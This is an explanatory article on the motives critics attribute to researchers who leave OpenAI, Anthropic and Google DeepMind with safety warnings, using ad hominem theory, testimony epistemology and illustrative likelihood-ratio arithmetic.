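# Motives Attributed to AI Safety Researchers Who Leave Their Companies

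## Who left, what did they say, and what motives were they given?

When researchers leave an AI company and warn about safety, critics sometimes respond by attributing motives to them. This has happened after departures from OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems. The warnings mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work, and superintelligence, which would exceed them. Many of those who left had worked on alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

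On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). The next day Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies the funding of political causes, called Coxon's post the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to win support for regulation by Democrats (reproduced in Townhall, *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, 2026). Thayer's post was about who arranged the announcement and why. He did not address there whether the companies are racing or whether the race is dangerous.

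Two years earlier, in May 2024, Jan Leike, who had just resigned as a head of safety research at OpenAI, wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that they should first have some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. LeCun was rude, but he addressed Leike's claim. If he was right about the state of AI, Leike's urgency was misplaced regardless of why he had resigned.

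A *motive attribution* is a claim about why a person gave a warning, made with or without a response to what the warning says. *Discounting* means believing a statement less because of the speaker's supposed motive. An article can attribute a motive without discounting the warning. Townhall, for example, concedes that nothing in its article "necessarily disproves Coxon's claims", then raises "pointed questions about what he stands to gain by making them" and leaves readers to decide whether to believe him less. A *leaver* is someone who resigned from or was dismissed by an AI company and then spoke publicly about safety.

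### Four kinds of motive

The simplest motive critics attribute to a leaver is **grievance**. They say the leaver is angry with the employer over something personal, such as a dismissal or a quarrel with a manager, and is using the warning to hit back. Critics can make this claim most easily when the company ended the employment. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. But an allegation of leaking concerns conduct and does not by itself show resentment.

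Another explanation is that the leaver was on the **losing side of an internal fight** and now presents the loss as a danger to the public. This explanation draws mostly on events at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, was one of the board members who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days. Sutskever and Leike also led the superalignment team, which OpenAI formed in July 2023 to keep future superhuman AI under human control. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of its computing power, which Lawfare noted was a large commitment for a company whose main expense is computing. It dissolved the team when the two men left in May 2024.

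The writer Ben Landau-Taylor responded by joking that "safetyists" cheer when they purge their factional rivals and complain when the rivals purge them. In *OpenAI*, the newsletter writer thezvi quoted the joke and objected that the people Landau-Taylor was mocking had made a conditional claim, that the board had a good reason to fire Altman *if* he was endangering humanity. Arthur Breitman offered a gentler version of Landau-Taylor's explanation. His best guess, in which he had low confidence, was that OpenAI's priorities had shifted and the safety teams were no longer getting staff or chips. Leike's own account was similar. He wrote that his team had struggled for computing power and that he had disagreed with the leadership for some time. Leike and his critics therefore largely agree that he lost an argument, but disagree about whether losing it counts against him.

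Critics who attribute a departure to **ideology** claim that the leaver's alarm about AI came from outside the company. The ideology is usually effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. Part of the movement funds and staffs work on catastrophic risks from AI, so critics look for EA grants and friendships in a leaver's past. They often also call the leaver a "doomer", a mostly pejorative word for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity. In an interview published in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon said he was "definitely a doomer" if the word means a person who expects us to die unless we change course.

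*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) gave the ideological account at length. Ben Goertzel, a long-standing AGI researcher, described Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who entered the industry and picked his moment to go public with help from an EA network. He also allowed that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", which separates this charge from one of lying. A critic who blames ideology can accept that the leaver is sincere and deny only that the job taught the leaver anything new.

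People who attribute a departure to **career or commercial gain** question the leaver's sincerity more directly. The alleged gain may be the leaver's own, in attention or a next job, or it may be the companies'. The companies' gain is usually described as regulatory capture, which means that a firm shapes regulation to its own advantage, in this case by frightening governments into rules that burden smaller competitors. Hindustan Times reports that some of Coxon's critics saw his exit as part of a coordinated plot for global regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Townhall adds a marketing motive, in which fear of AI advertises the power of the product.

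Two features of employment contracts also bring money into these disputes. The first is vesting, when shares granted to an employee become the employee's own. Anthropic requires six months' service before shares vest, and Coxon left after four, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, which relays an interview he gave to Axios. He therefore gave up his Anthropic shares, though he still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

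The other is the non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise a former employer. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI's exit papers contained one that lasted for life and barred signatories from even mentioning it. Staff who did not sign within sixty days stood to lose equity that had already vested, as Piper explained in posts that thezvi reproduced. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and said this meant giving up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI told reporters that it had never cancelled the shares of anyone who declined, so the figure is what Kokotajlo believed he was risking, not necessarily what he lost. Terms like these also make quiet exits hard to interpret, because people who left OpenAI politely in that period may have approved of the company or may simply have signed the agreement.

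### The departures

News outlets have kept running lists of these exits. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* covers a single week in February 2026, and NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* followed Coxon's resignation. The table lists the cases that recur in the argument about motives.

| Date | Person | Role | Resigned or dismissed | Main claim | Motives attributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and other founders of Anthropic | Senior research and policy staff, OpenAI | Resigned | Little public explanation at the time | Commercial gain, in the later charge that AI companies use fear as marketing |
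| February 2024 | William Saunders | Superalignment team, OpenAI | Resigned | "No comment" at first; later compared OpenAI to the Titanic | — |
| April 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment team, OpenAI | Dismissed | Said afterwards that OpenAI's security was too weak | None as such; OpenAI alleged a leak |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, OpenAI | Resigned | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly around AGI | Ideology: an "AI-doomer" advocate in Townhall |
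| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, OpenAI | Resigned | No safety complaint; confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI | Defeat in an internal fight |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | Co-lead of superalignment, OpenAI | Resigned | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Defeat in an internal fight |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Senior adviser on AGI readiness, OpenAI | Resigned | Neither OpenAI nor any other leading company is ready for AGI | — |
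| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic | Resigned | The "world is in peril"; constant pressure to set aside what matters most | — |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | Research scientist, OpenAI | Resigned | Advertising in ChatGPT gives OpenAI reasons to override its own rules | — |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic; earlier OpenAI | Resigned | Companies are gambling with human lives | Ideology in Goertzel; possible gain in Townhall; a PR operation, according to Thayer |
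| September 2026 | Robert O'Callahan | Engineer on chip-design tools, Google DeepMind | Resigned | AI is advancing too fast | — |

A dash is weak evidence that nobody questioned a person's motives. Critics post in many places, and somebody may well have questioned Sharma's or Hitzig's motives without appearing in any round-up. Tech Brew complained about staff who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns" and then disappear, but it was criticizing how little their warnings contain, not their motives.

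Attributed motives can also be flattering, as Sutskever's case shows. NDTV states that he stepped down over disagreements about how OpenAI handled safety research. In his announcement, which thezvi reprinted in full, he praised the leadership, said he was leaving for a project that was personally meaningful to him, and mentioned no such disagreements. He may have had safety reasons that he kept to himself, but a writer who attributes them to him is guessing at a motive just as much as Landau-Taylor was. It would be inconsistent to accept that guess and reject Landau-Taylor's because it is unkind.

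Not everyone who left worked on safety. Coxon did pretraining research, the early stage of building a model in which engineers feed it huge amounts of text, images and code. A former colleague, Will DePue, told Hindustan Times that Coxon was a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. O'Callahan improved tools for designing hardware, on a team whose chips were meant to make AI faster and cheaper. Both men still gave safety, or the speed of AI progress, as their reason for leaving. Two others who left Google DeepMind in 2026, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, had worked on AGI safety there, according to Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*.

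A safety researcher whose team has lost its budget has a professional stake in claiming that safety needs more money. That motive does not fit Coxon and O'Callahan, who did not work on safety teams. But they probably saw less of their employers' safety work than safety researchers did. Coxon told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its rivals, and that he worried about where competition would lead.

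Unusually, O'Callahan addressed several motives that might be attributed to him before anyone pressed them. According to Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'*, he had chosen his leaving date some time earlier because of a backpacking trip, and he called its closeness to the other resignations a coincidence. Ten months before he resigned from Google DeepMind, he had already written in *AI And Jesus In Late 2025* that AI "will most likely be disastrous for humanity" (O'Callahan, 2025). He was also open about his Christian faith, and told colleagues that a follower of Jesus should not ignore the effects of his work. Critics who wanted to call his warning ideological could therefore cite his own published statements.

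### Who is speaking

Three groups of people attribute motives to the researchers who leave. They have different knowledge and different interests, so lumping them together as "the industry" or "critics" will lead to mistakes about the cases.

Employers know a departing researcher's personnel record and have the most to lose from the warning, but in the best-documented cases their public replies did not question the researcher's motives. Altman wrote that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do", and a longer statement from Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and described the company's strategy. thezvi found nothing new in that statement and thought it failed to address Leike's concerns. That criticism is fair, but the statement did not attack Leike personally. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, as saying of Coxon,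 "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Google declined to comment on O'Callahan, according to *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Managers may have said something different in private or to reporters off the record.

Another group consists of investors, public officials and executives of other firms with money in AI. They rarely know the leaver, but they can influence whether a warning leads to regulation. David Sacks, a venture investor and White House adviser on AI, discussed Coxon on the *All-In* podcast. According to *Follow the Power*, a newsletter post by amuseonx that takes his side, Sacks went through the timing of the announcement and its press coverage, which bears on motive and coordination. He also asked what Coxon had brought forward, since Coxon had produced no document and revealed no concealed incident. That question concerns evidence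 and would be reasonable whatever Coxon's motives were. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not comment on motive. He said he admired Coxon's courage, questioned his claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

Independent commentators, such as Thayer, Goertzel and Landau-Taylor, made most of the explicit attributions in the table. They are independent only in that they neither employed the leaver nor speak for a government, and several have commitments of their own. Thayer's organisation opposes much of the philanthropy he was tracing, and Goertzel has spent decades trying to build AGI. These commentators usually work from public evidence such as grant records, old posts and the order in which accounts shared an announcement, which can establish who knew whom but is much weaker evidence of why someone resigned.

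## When is a speaker's motive a good reason to believe a warning less?

Even if a critic proves that a researcher left an AI company in anger, or had decided years earlier that AI would end badly, it does not follow that the company is safe. Logicians call an argument that draws this conclusion a *circumstantial ad hominem*. An ad hominem argument answers a claim by pointing to something about the person who made it, and the circumstantial version points to the person's interests or affiliations.

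The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners who produce studies showing that their pollution is within the legal limit. Opponents may dismiss the studies as self-serving. Dismissing them for that reason alone would be a fallacy, an argument that seems better than it is, because a study that suits its author can still be sound. According to *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, textbooks typically define the circumstantial ad hominem as an allegation that someone's position comes from self-interest or dogmatic bias. That definition covers both the charge that researchers who leave want money or attention and the charge that they adopted EA's views without thinking for themselves. The textbooks treat all such allegations as irrelevant to the merits of the position, which is too strict.

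### Rejecting a claim or giving it less weight

The philosopher Douglas Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, discussed a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. The child answers, "You smoke yourself." It is reasonable for the child to doubt the parent's sincerity, but a fallacy to conclude that the argument against smoking is worthless, since the parent's evidence about diseased lungs is as good as before. The parent can answer the doubt about her sincerity, for instance by explaining that she has tried to stop and that nicotine is addictive.

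Walton attached a set of questions to arguments of this type, including how good the evidence for the personal allegation is and whether the speaker's character matters to the dispute at all. The most useful question here is whether the critic concludes that the claim is false, or only that the speaker's word for it deserves less weight beside the rest of the evidence. "Coxon has friends in EA, so the companies are not racing" would be a fallacy. It might be reasonable to cite those friendships as grounds for being slower to take his word for where the race leads, if they are real and there is some reason to think they shaped his judgement.

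Walton used "circumstantial" more narrowly than the textbooks do, for cases like the smoking parent, where someone's conduct conflicts with their argument. The wider sense suits disputes about departing researchers better, because most charges against them concern bias or gain rather than hypocrisy. Other philosophers agree with Walton on the main point. Woods, in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, held that a critic makes no logical mistake by concluding only that there is provisional reason to doubt an opponent's good faith.

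Some critics object that a person's situation makes it inappropriate for that person to argue a certain point, a kind of attack Krabbe and Walton (1993) examined in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* For example, a critic might say that a researcher who took a salary for building AI has no business warning about it. Even if that is a fair moral complaint, it gives no reason to think that the researcher is unreliable or that the warning is mistaken.

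Many warnings rest partly on a departing researcher's word, and philosophers disagree about when anyone may rely on another person's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists think that a hearer needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists think that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is a *defeater*, which is a reason to think that the statement is false or unlikely to be true. A motive to mislead matters on both views, because it weakens the reductionist's case for relying on the speaker and may be a defeater for the non-reductionist. A defeater can also make a belief less justified without making it unjustified, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* explains.

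The entry on testimony also retells a case from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. Fred, who is normally reliable, tells Wilma that Barney has been at a conference all day. Fred made this up for reasons of his own, but Barney happened to be there. Wilma's belief is true, but Goldberg's intuition is that she does not know it. Similarly, proof that a departing researcher had lied about what he saw would remove a reason to believe that his company was careless, but the company might still be careless.

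### Other causes and costs

In the early 1970s, the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed the **discounting principle**, which says that people credit a cause less when they know of another plausible cause for the same event. For example, a researcher might resign and say that her employer neglects safety. Her resignation looks like strong evidence of neglect if no one can think of another explanation, but weaker evidence if a rival had just offered to double her pay, because the offer alone might have been enough to make her leave.

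However, the offer and the neglect could both be real. Learning about the offer should move our opinion of the company back towards what it was before she resigned, but not make it any better than that. The offer also explains her resignation much better than it explains her warning, since she could have taken the new job and said nothing. A critic who wants to discount the warning therefore needs to identify a motive she had for giving it, but often has only a motive for leaving.

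Kelley's **augmentation principle** works in the other direction. When people act despite risk or sacrifice, observers infer that they must have had a strong reason. The money Kokotajlo put at risk and the shares Coxon gave up make greed a poor explanation. These sacrifices and risks do much less to rebut the charge of ideology, because a committed person will also make sacrifices for a mistaken belief. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement is good evidence that he meant what he said about the company and weaker evidence that he was right.

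*The Augmentation Effect* applies a similar idea to how people choose a method for reaching a goal. They may infer that a method which damages their other goals must serve this one especially well. A reader who admires a leaver's sacrifice can make a similar mistake, concluding that a warning must be true because the leaver gave up a great deal to give it. Laboratory studies can show how closely people follow Kelley's principles, but the principles also make sense as rough rules for weighing evidence.

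### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how far a motive should lower belief in a warning. According to the encyclopedia's entry on fallacies, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford judge an argument by how its evidence relates to its claim, not by its form. On their account, two ad hominem arguments of the same form can differ in strength, and two people can disagree about the same argument because they started with different beliefs.

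The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a warning supports a claim. It is the probability of the warning if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that before anyone speaks, we think there is a 30 percent chance that a company neglects safety. A neutral leaver, with no special stake, would warn the public with probability 0.40 if the company neglects safety and 0.05 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 0.40 divided by 0.05, or 8.

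Among 1,000 companies like this one, 300 would neglect safety, and 120 of those would produce a warning. Of the other 700, 35 would produce one. So 120 of the 155 warnings would be correct, and a warning from the neutral leaver should raise our estimate of the chance of neglect from 30 to 77 percent. Multiplying the starting odds (0.30/0.70, or about 0.43) by the ratio of eight gives odds of about 3.4 to 1, which is the same 77 percent.

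A committed leaver, who already believed that AI companies are reckless, warns more readily. The probability of a warning is 0.60 if the company neglects safety and 0.30 if it does not, a ratio of only 2. Among the 1,000 companies, this gives 180 correct warnings and 210 false ones, so the chance of neglect after a warning is 46 percent. The table adds three more invented leavers.

| Leaver | Chance of warning if the company neglects safety | Chance of warning if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of neglect after the warning |
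|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 77% |
| Committed | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 46% |
| Angry but accurate | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 77% |
| Would warn regardless | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 30% |
| Warns more often about careful companies | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 18% |

The commitment makes the warning much weaker evidence, but the warning still raises the chance of neglect from 30 to 46 percent. A critic who says "he would have said that anyway" can dismiss the warning entirely only if the leaver would have been just as likely to warn about a careful company. In that case the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 30 percent. To argue for a chance below 30 percent, the critic would have to show that the leaver was *more* likely to warn if the company was careful, and none of the motives that critics usually allege has that effect.

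Anger doesn't necessarily weaken a warning either. The angry leaver in the table is twice as likely to speak as the neutral one, whether or not the company neglects safety, so the ratio stays at 8. Resentment may lead someone to say something a more contented colleague would keep quiet about. To justify believing a warning less because of the speaker's motive, a critic has to show that the motive raises the chance of a false warning by a larger factor than the chance of a true one.

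Nobody knows these probabilities for a real person, but a person's record gives some clues. O'Callahan's earlier writing made his general warning predictable, so we learn little from it about what he saw at Google. Coxon is harder to judge, because Goertzel and DePue described him so differently. If DePue is right that Coxon was not especially vocal about safety, it is less clear that he would have warned about any AI company he worked for.

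Walton would have resisted putting numbers on this. He distinguished everyday presumptive reasoning from probabilistic reasoning because a presumption can fail in special circumstances that nobody could list in advance. He discusses a hunter who answers a critic by pointing out that the critic eats meat. In his account, this attack on the critic's sincerity shifts the burden of proof to the critic. A departing researcher whose sincerity is attacked would likewise need to offer more than their own word. The two approaches give similar advice here, since extra evidence would also change the probabilities.

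### Which claims depend on trust

The leaver's motive matters most when readers have no other way to judge a claim, such as a report of a private conversation. If nobody else was in the room, readers can only consider whether the speaker is honest and remembers it well, so a reason to exaggerate is directly relevant.

Forecasts also depend heavily on trust, because no document can settle a claim about systems that do not exist yet. Coxon's claim that companies are gambling with human lives is partly a forecast of this kind. Someone who accepts it because an Anthropic researcher made it is relying on his judgement, and should rely on it less if there is evidence that he held the same view before he had any inside knowledge. But a forecaster can also give reasons that other people can examine. If Jan Leike argues that nobody knows how to control a system smarter than its makers, a reader can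 study the research on control without knowing anything about Leike.

Motive matters much less once documents or colleagues confirm a claim. Anyone with a copy of OpenAI's exit papers could check whether they contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Leike's complaint that his team struggled for computing power was harder to check, and readers outside OpenAI had to take his word for it in May 2024. But OpenAI had promised the team a definite share, so its records could confirm or refute the complaint. Motive remains slightly relevant even to documents, because a hostile former employee can choose which genuine ones to release, though readers can ask for the missing ones.

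### Several leavers from one network

Several warnings can make up for the possible bias in one, but only to the extent that the witnesses are independent. Two leavers are independent if, given the facts about the company, learning that one of them warned does not change the chance that the other would. We can then multiply their likelihood ratios. In the invented example, warnings from three independent leavers of the committed type have a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which makes them as persuasive as a warning from one neutral leaver. If the second and third leavers only repeat the first, the combined ratio is still 2, the same as for one warning.

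Researchers who leave usually fall between these extremes. People from one social network may have read the same books, heard about the same meeting from the same colleague or encouraged each other to speak. Members of OpenAI's superalignment team probably took the job because they already thought advanced AI was dangerous, so their agreement on that point adds little evidence. Their reports about OpenAI can add more. Leike complained about computing power and Leopold Aschenbrenner about weak security, and either man could have been right even if the other was wrong.

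Parker Thayer's claim that a well-funded operation lay behind Coxon's announcement could be true even if Coxon had reached his conclusions alone. In that case, the operation's publicity affected how many people heard him but not how likely he was to be right. Its involvement would matter more if it had persuaded him of those conclusions. Such an operation could also mislead the public by promoting only the leavers who are alarmed, which would make their warnings seem more typical of departing staff than they are. Non-disparagement agreements have the opposite effect because they keep critics quiet.

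### Applying the test to people who stay

The same standard applies to reassurances from executives and employees with shares, who also have motives. Palomar College's *Ad Hominem* points out that people in law, journalism, politics and business rightly watch for conflicts of interest, and that judges must withdraw from cases where their personal interests could sway them. Someone whose savings depend on an AI company's share price has such a conflict when asked whether the company is safe.

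To continue the invented example, suppose that an executive would publicly call the company safe with probability 0.90 if it takes safety seriously and 0.80 if it does not. The reassurance should lower our estimate of neglect from 30 percent to about 28 percent. The executive may be sincere, but we learn little from the statement because we would have expected it in either case. Ten employees who say the same thing do not provide ten independent opinions if they share a management, an internal culture and an interest in the same stock. Staff who stay may well know more about current safety work than those who leave, which is a good reason to want their evidence in a form that others can check.

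A statement against the speaker's interest should carry more weight, but critics have to decide what that interest is. When Dario Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, he seemed to be speaking against his own company's interest. But if fear of AI helps Anthropic as marketing or as a route to regulatory capture, as some critics believe, his statement wasn't against its interest. Those critics should give extra weight to an Anthropic executive who plays down the danger. If they dismiss alarm as marketing and also dismiss reassurance as self-defence, they are discounting whatever the company's staff say about the danger, and they can't use their theory about motives to tell a careful company from a careless one.

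## Were leavers dismissed as disgruntled or unreliable employees?

OpenAI replied publicly to Leopold Aschenbrenner, to an open letter by AI company staff in 2024 and to a court brief by former employees in 2025. Anthropic replied to Mrinank Sharma in 2026. Neither company called anyone disgruntled, bitter or unstable in these replies. The closest they came was to allege misconduct, correct a job description or mention where someone now worked.

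Most of the ruder remarks were anonymous. After Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, the commentator John David Pressman complained, in a post that thezvi reproduced, about people writing "lolol now the real engineers can get to work". The joke belittles safety researchers' work but doesn't imply that they were resentful.

### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

The first report of Aschenbrenner's dismissal, in April 2024, relied on an unnamed source. Woo and Palazzolo, reporters at the technology news site The Information, could not say what he had allegedly leaked, but they described him as an ally of Sutskever and recalled Sutskever's part in the attempt to remove Altman. Readers therefore learned of his tie to Sutskever before they could judge the allegation.

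Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises the account Aschenbrenner gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. He had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its algorithmic secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). He said colleagues and some of the leadership mostly found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to two or so board members, and HR then gave him an official warning. According to Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, HR also told him that worrying about spying by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

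OpenAI dismissed him several months later over a different document, which set out ideas about safety and security measures on the way to AGI. He had taken out anything sensitive and sent it to three outside researchers for comment, which he said was normal at the company. He also said a lawyer had asked him whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to OpenAI, and that the company told him the earlier memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning".

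OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said that the concerns he had raised internally, including with the board, "did not lead to his separation" (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*). OpenAI accused him of a leak, but according to NDTV, the spokesperson also told Business Insider that "we share his commitment to building safe AGI", while disagreeing with many of his claims about the company's work.

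These accounts contradict each other about why he lost his job, and both sides have an interest in their own version. A company does not want to admit that it punished someone for reporting weak security, and a dismissed employee would rather have lost his job for that than for carelessness. Outsiders can judge one detail a little better. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI objected to a line in the document about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, and that the company had already published its aim of solving alignment within four years. That aim suggests a similar timetable, though it is not quite the same as an internal plan.

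More personal descriptions of Aschenbrenner appeared in October 2025, from Goldman's interviews with more than a dozen people who knew him, many of whom spoke anonymously. A current OpenAI researcher said he was never afraid to "piss off the higher-ups", to a degree the researcher found alarming. A former employee called him "a bit abrasive". Two people said they heard him tell Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. Both men denied this through spokespeople, and the alleged remark played no part in Aschenbrenner's dismissal.

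The story about the chips, if true, makes the allegation of leaking somewhat more believable, but his manners have no bearing on it. If anything, the complaint that he annoyed his superiors in meetings suggests he was criticising them well before they dismissed him.

OpenAI responded similarly in February 2026, after it dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. CNN, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, an accusation she called "absolutely false". The company also said her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. We learn little from such denials, because a company would issue one whether or not it had retaliated.

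### The Right to Warn letter and Kokotajlo's exit

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter, which asked for protection for staff who raise safety concerns. They said confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first.

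Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reprints OpenAI's reply to the newspaper, which does not mention motives. A spokeswoman said that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep talking to governments and civil society. OpenAI also set up an anonymous hotline for employees with concerns. The spokeswoman did not attack the signatories personally or respond to the charge of racing.

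Kokotajlo was hard to dismiss as a disgruntled ex-employee. He had resigned, and in a discussion that simeon_c started on the forum LessWrong, he explained why he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He wanted to be able to criticise the company later, but he added, "I'm not sure what I'd want to say yet", and said that media attention scared him a little. He was also still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

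He clarified there what he meant by giving up 85 percent of his family's net worth. Another user asked whether the family had $100 and he gave up $85, or whether it had $15 left after he gave up $85, and he said the second. By his estimate, he was giving up more than five times what the family kept. Kokotajlo made his choice before Altman gave the public assurance, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that OpenAI would not take back vested equity.

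Refusing to sign may have rewarded him in another way, by improving his standing among people whose opinion he valued. The user simeon_c proposed that funders of AI safety compensate him, and another participant argued that anyone who had signed such an agreement should be ruled out of leadership in the field. But he told them that he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it, and that they shouldn't worry about his family, who were doing fine.

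### Sharma's letter

Sharma announced his resignation from Anthropic on 9 February 2026 by posting the letter he had sent to colleagues. Journalists questioned the letter's clarity more than his character. Both CNN and Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) called it "cryptic". CNN added that it referred only vaguely to Anthropic and did not say why he was leaving. In its most pointed passage, Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", which could describe a serious failure at Anthropic or an ordinary experience at almost any employer.

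Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's research, and that he was not the head of safety and had not been in charge of its broader safeguards. This comes closest of all the companies' replies to calling a leaver junior, but it may simply have been a correction, since a reader could easily mistake leading the Safeguards Research team, as Sharma did, for responsibility for all of Anthropic's safety work. His rank would matter if he had accused Anthropic of a particular failure, because it affects how much of the company he could see. But he made no such accusation, and no job at Anthropic would qualify someone to settle the claim that "the world is in peril."

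The letter is too vague to reveal much about Anthropic, and critics can say so without speculating about Sharma's state of mind. Zoë Hitzig gave a more specific warning when she resigned from OpenAI the same week. She argued that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and that advertising could exploit what they had shared.

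### Motive attacks in court

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders, asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk accused OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit mission he had helped establish, and the former employees agreed that it was abandoning that mission. OpenAI told the press that its nonprofit would remain and that its commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. It said that Musk's own AI company, xAI, had the same structure, as did Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work" (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*).

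That clause is the clearest hint about motive in any of OpenAI's replies. Fortune reported that the company repeated it almost word for word when former employees wrote to state regulators. It can suggest that the critics are helping a competitor, or that they are hypocrites for objecting to a structure their new employer already has, though OpenAI did not explicitly make either charge. The second charge is weak because the brief objected to OpenAI breaking promises it had made as a nonprofit. OpenAI itself told Fortune that the other companies do not support a nonprofit.

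The charge of helping a competitor fits Todor Markov best, since he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. OpenAI mentioned only his employer, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. His salary and his savings therefore gave him opposite interests.

Markov was far more personal than OpenAI had been. In a declaration attached to the brief, he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. He inferred from this that Altman was probably lying about other important matters too. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to accept the brief because, she said, it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before her. She therefore made no finding about whether its signatories were honest.

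One of the twelve, Rosie Campbell, testified when the case reached trial in May 2026. She had left OpenAI after it dissolved the AGI readiness team she worked on, so a lawyer could easily have suggested that she was resentful. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), the cross-examiner instead asked whether she understood that developing AI required enormous amounts of computing power. She agreed that commercial products did, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

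OpenAI's lawyer Randall Jackson was harder on David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. Jackson attacked Schizer's competence, arguing that he knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he did not need to know about AI to explain a nonprofit board's duty to its mission.

Most of the reported attacks on honesty at the trial were aimed at Altman. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Sutskever and other former OpenAI figures to challenge Altman's credibility. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for challenging Musk over AI safety. If that is right, the crudest insult to someone who raised safety came from Musk. The jury found for OpenAI and Altman, but the verdict doesn't show what the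 jurors thought of Campbell.

### Does a grievance explain the warnings?

Aschenbrenner began criticising OpenAI's security months before it dismissed him. OpenAI acknowledged in its denial that he had raised concerns with the board while he worked there. Anger at his dismissal does not explain how he came to hold those concerns, though it may explain why he repeated them on a podcast or how harshly he put them.

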